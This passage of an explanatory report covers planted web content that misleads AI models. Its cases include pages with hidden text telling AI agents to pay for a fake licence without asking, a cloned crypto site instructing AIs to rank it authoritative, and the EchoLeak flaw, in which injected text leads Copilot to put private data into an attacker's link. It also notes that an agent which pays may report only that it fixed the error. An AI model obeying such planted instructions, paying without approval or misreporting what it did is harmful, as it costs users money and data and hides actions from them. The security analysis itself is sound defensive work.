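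Ray and another search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, say that Google already has databases of vetted business details and should take phone numbers only from those. Ray would also have Google stop showing AI summaries when people search for these numbers. Either change would also protect customers from numbers that are merely out of date.

### Pages that ask AI agents to pay

Rivlin and Hannon made the calls and approved the payments themselves. In one of the two campaigns that Zscaler found, a site posing as the documentation for a software library contains instructions for AI agents to pay $3 for a fake licence without asking anyone. The instructions are in text outside the visible area and in data meant for search engines. The site provides a card payment link and code that sends a similar sum in cryptocurrency. Human visitors also see these options, so the author was trying to catch both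 people and AI agents.

The four models that paid in Zscaler's test were two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent ran in a sealed environment with no real money. Zscaler gave it no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible damage.

There is no confirmed victim outside the test. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received only larger payments, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier frauds. The account would not show card payments. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the charge small on purpose, because a charge of $1 to $5 attracts little attention and fits within most agents' spending limits. The attacker would need 256 payments of $3 to collect the $768 that Rivlin agreed to pay.

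The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site where people track their cryptocurrency. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the authoritative DeBank site. No model accepted the copy as legitimate when also given the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else. As in the experiments with planted falsehoods, having a correct page among the passages gave a lot of protection.

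### A flaw in an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's email and files, so an attacker who controls it could expose private data as well as change answers. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a flaw that could have made the assistant send such data to an outsider. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The fix was in place by June, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

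Willison had seen the general pattern in a dozen other products. An attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read, and the assistant then looks up private information and puts it in a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Usually the user has to click the link, but EchoLeak required no action from the user. This kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them would prevent it.

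The instructions in the EchoLeak case came from the researchers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker obtained sensitive user data through the flaw. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after the flaw became public. CISA rated the technical impact "total" and listed no known exploitation. Its assessment can't rule out undetected theft, but EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because no loss has been confirmed.

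### Wrong beliefs and unauthorised actions

The table compares the seven cases. "Question" here means the question or task that leads the assistant to the text.

| Case | Did the author need to predict the question? | Actual or possible harm | Could the user notice? | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | No, the joke was for other people | Wrong belief | Yes, from common sense | None |
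| Hot-dog page | Yes | Wrong belief | By checking the source | None, a demonstration |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | No | Biased recommendations | By reading the link or the saved memories | None reported |
| Alibaba Cloud's tool | No | Private details sent out | By reading the tool's output | None reported |
| False phone numbers | Yes, but it is easy to guess | Wrong belief, then a payment the user approves | Often only when the charge appears | Identified victims |
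| Payment pages for agents | Only the general subject | Payment without the user's approval | From a small charge, if they see it | None confirmed |
| EchoLeak | No | Private data sent out | Probably not | None reported |

The only identified victims in these cases acted on a false belief. No agent misused their accounts, and the assistant, if one was involved, only supplied a phone number. An assistant with no permissions can therefore still contribute to a loss of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

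A user's wrong belief leaves time for someone to intervene. Rivlin was suspicious of an unfamiliar company name on his card charge, and American Express stopped Hannon's payment even though she had approved it. But an agent that pays for a false licence may report only that it has fixed the error, and with EchoLeak the user might have seen nothing.

But permissions also limit what an attacker can take. An attacker could take $4,500 from a person with a credit card, but no more than $5 from an agent with a $5 spending limit.

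Criminals who plant false phone numbers have to predict what people will ask, so they concentrate on well-known brands, and people who ask about those brands are more at risk. Planted instructions don't depend on predicting the question, so they can also affect people who ask about less popular subjects.

### Which incidents become public

A case report can prove that a type of harm is possible and give some idea of its size, but it can't show how common the harm is because it doesn't count the people who asked a similar question and weren't harmed. Rivlin's story, for example, doesn't show whether he was the only victim that year or one of 50,000.

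After the glue episode, Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which AI Overviews appeared. Those violations involve harmful or obscene text, so a wrong answer such as an outdated refund period wouldn't count. Each distinct query also counts only once, however many people typed it.

Striking attacks are much more likely to become public than dull errors, because researchers look for attacks and get credit for publishing them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four teams that published attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026. A customer who tries to return her shoes on day 45, because her assistant found an old Marlow's page that gave a 60-day return period, will probably argue with the shop and go home. She may never learn what caused the mistake, and newspapers wouldn't report it.

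Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose outdated pages cost 10,000 people a refund and planted instructions harm ten people, and the news covers one of the refund cases and five of the planted-instruction cases. A reader would find five times as many reports of attacks as of outdated pages, although outdated pages had harmed a thousand times as many people.

Security reporting systems treat even planted text inconsistently. EchoLeak has an official vulnerability number, although it has no known victims. When the researchers behind the 374-brand study reported false phone numbers to Google, the company classified misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for its vulnerability programme, according to Globes. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's replies vary. Security teams' records can therefore omit fraud that relies on false statements.

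Some public accounts also overstate what happened. During the glue episode, Google said many widely shared screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant. Google had an interest in saying so, but a collection of viral examples could easily include errors that never occurred.

Incident databases can add mistakes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor with AI-written summaries of news reports. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to the campaigns that Zscaler found, though Zscaler confirmed no losses. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to "over 50 companies", but Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies. Anyone who counted incidents from such entries would count some attempts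 as losses.

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. A user may not realise that a saved instruction is making their assistant favour a company, and an attacker who copies email leaves the originals in the inbox. The lack of confirmed victims for most of these attacks is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.
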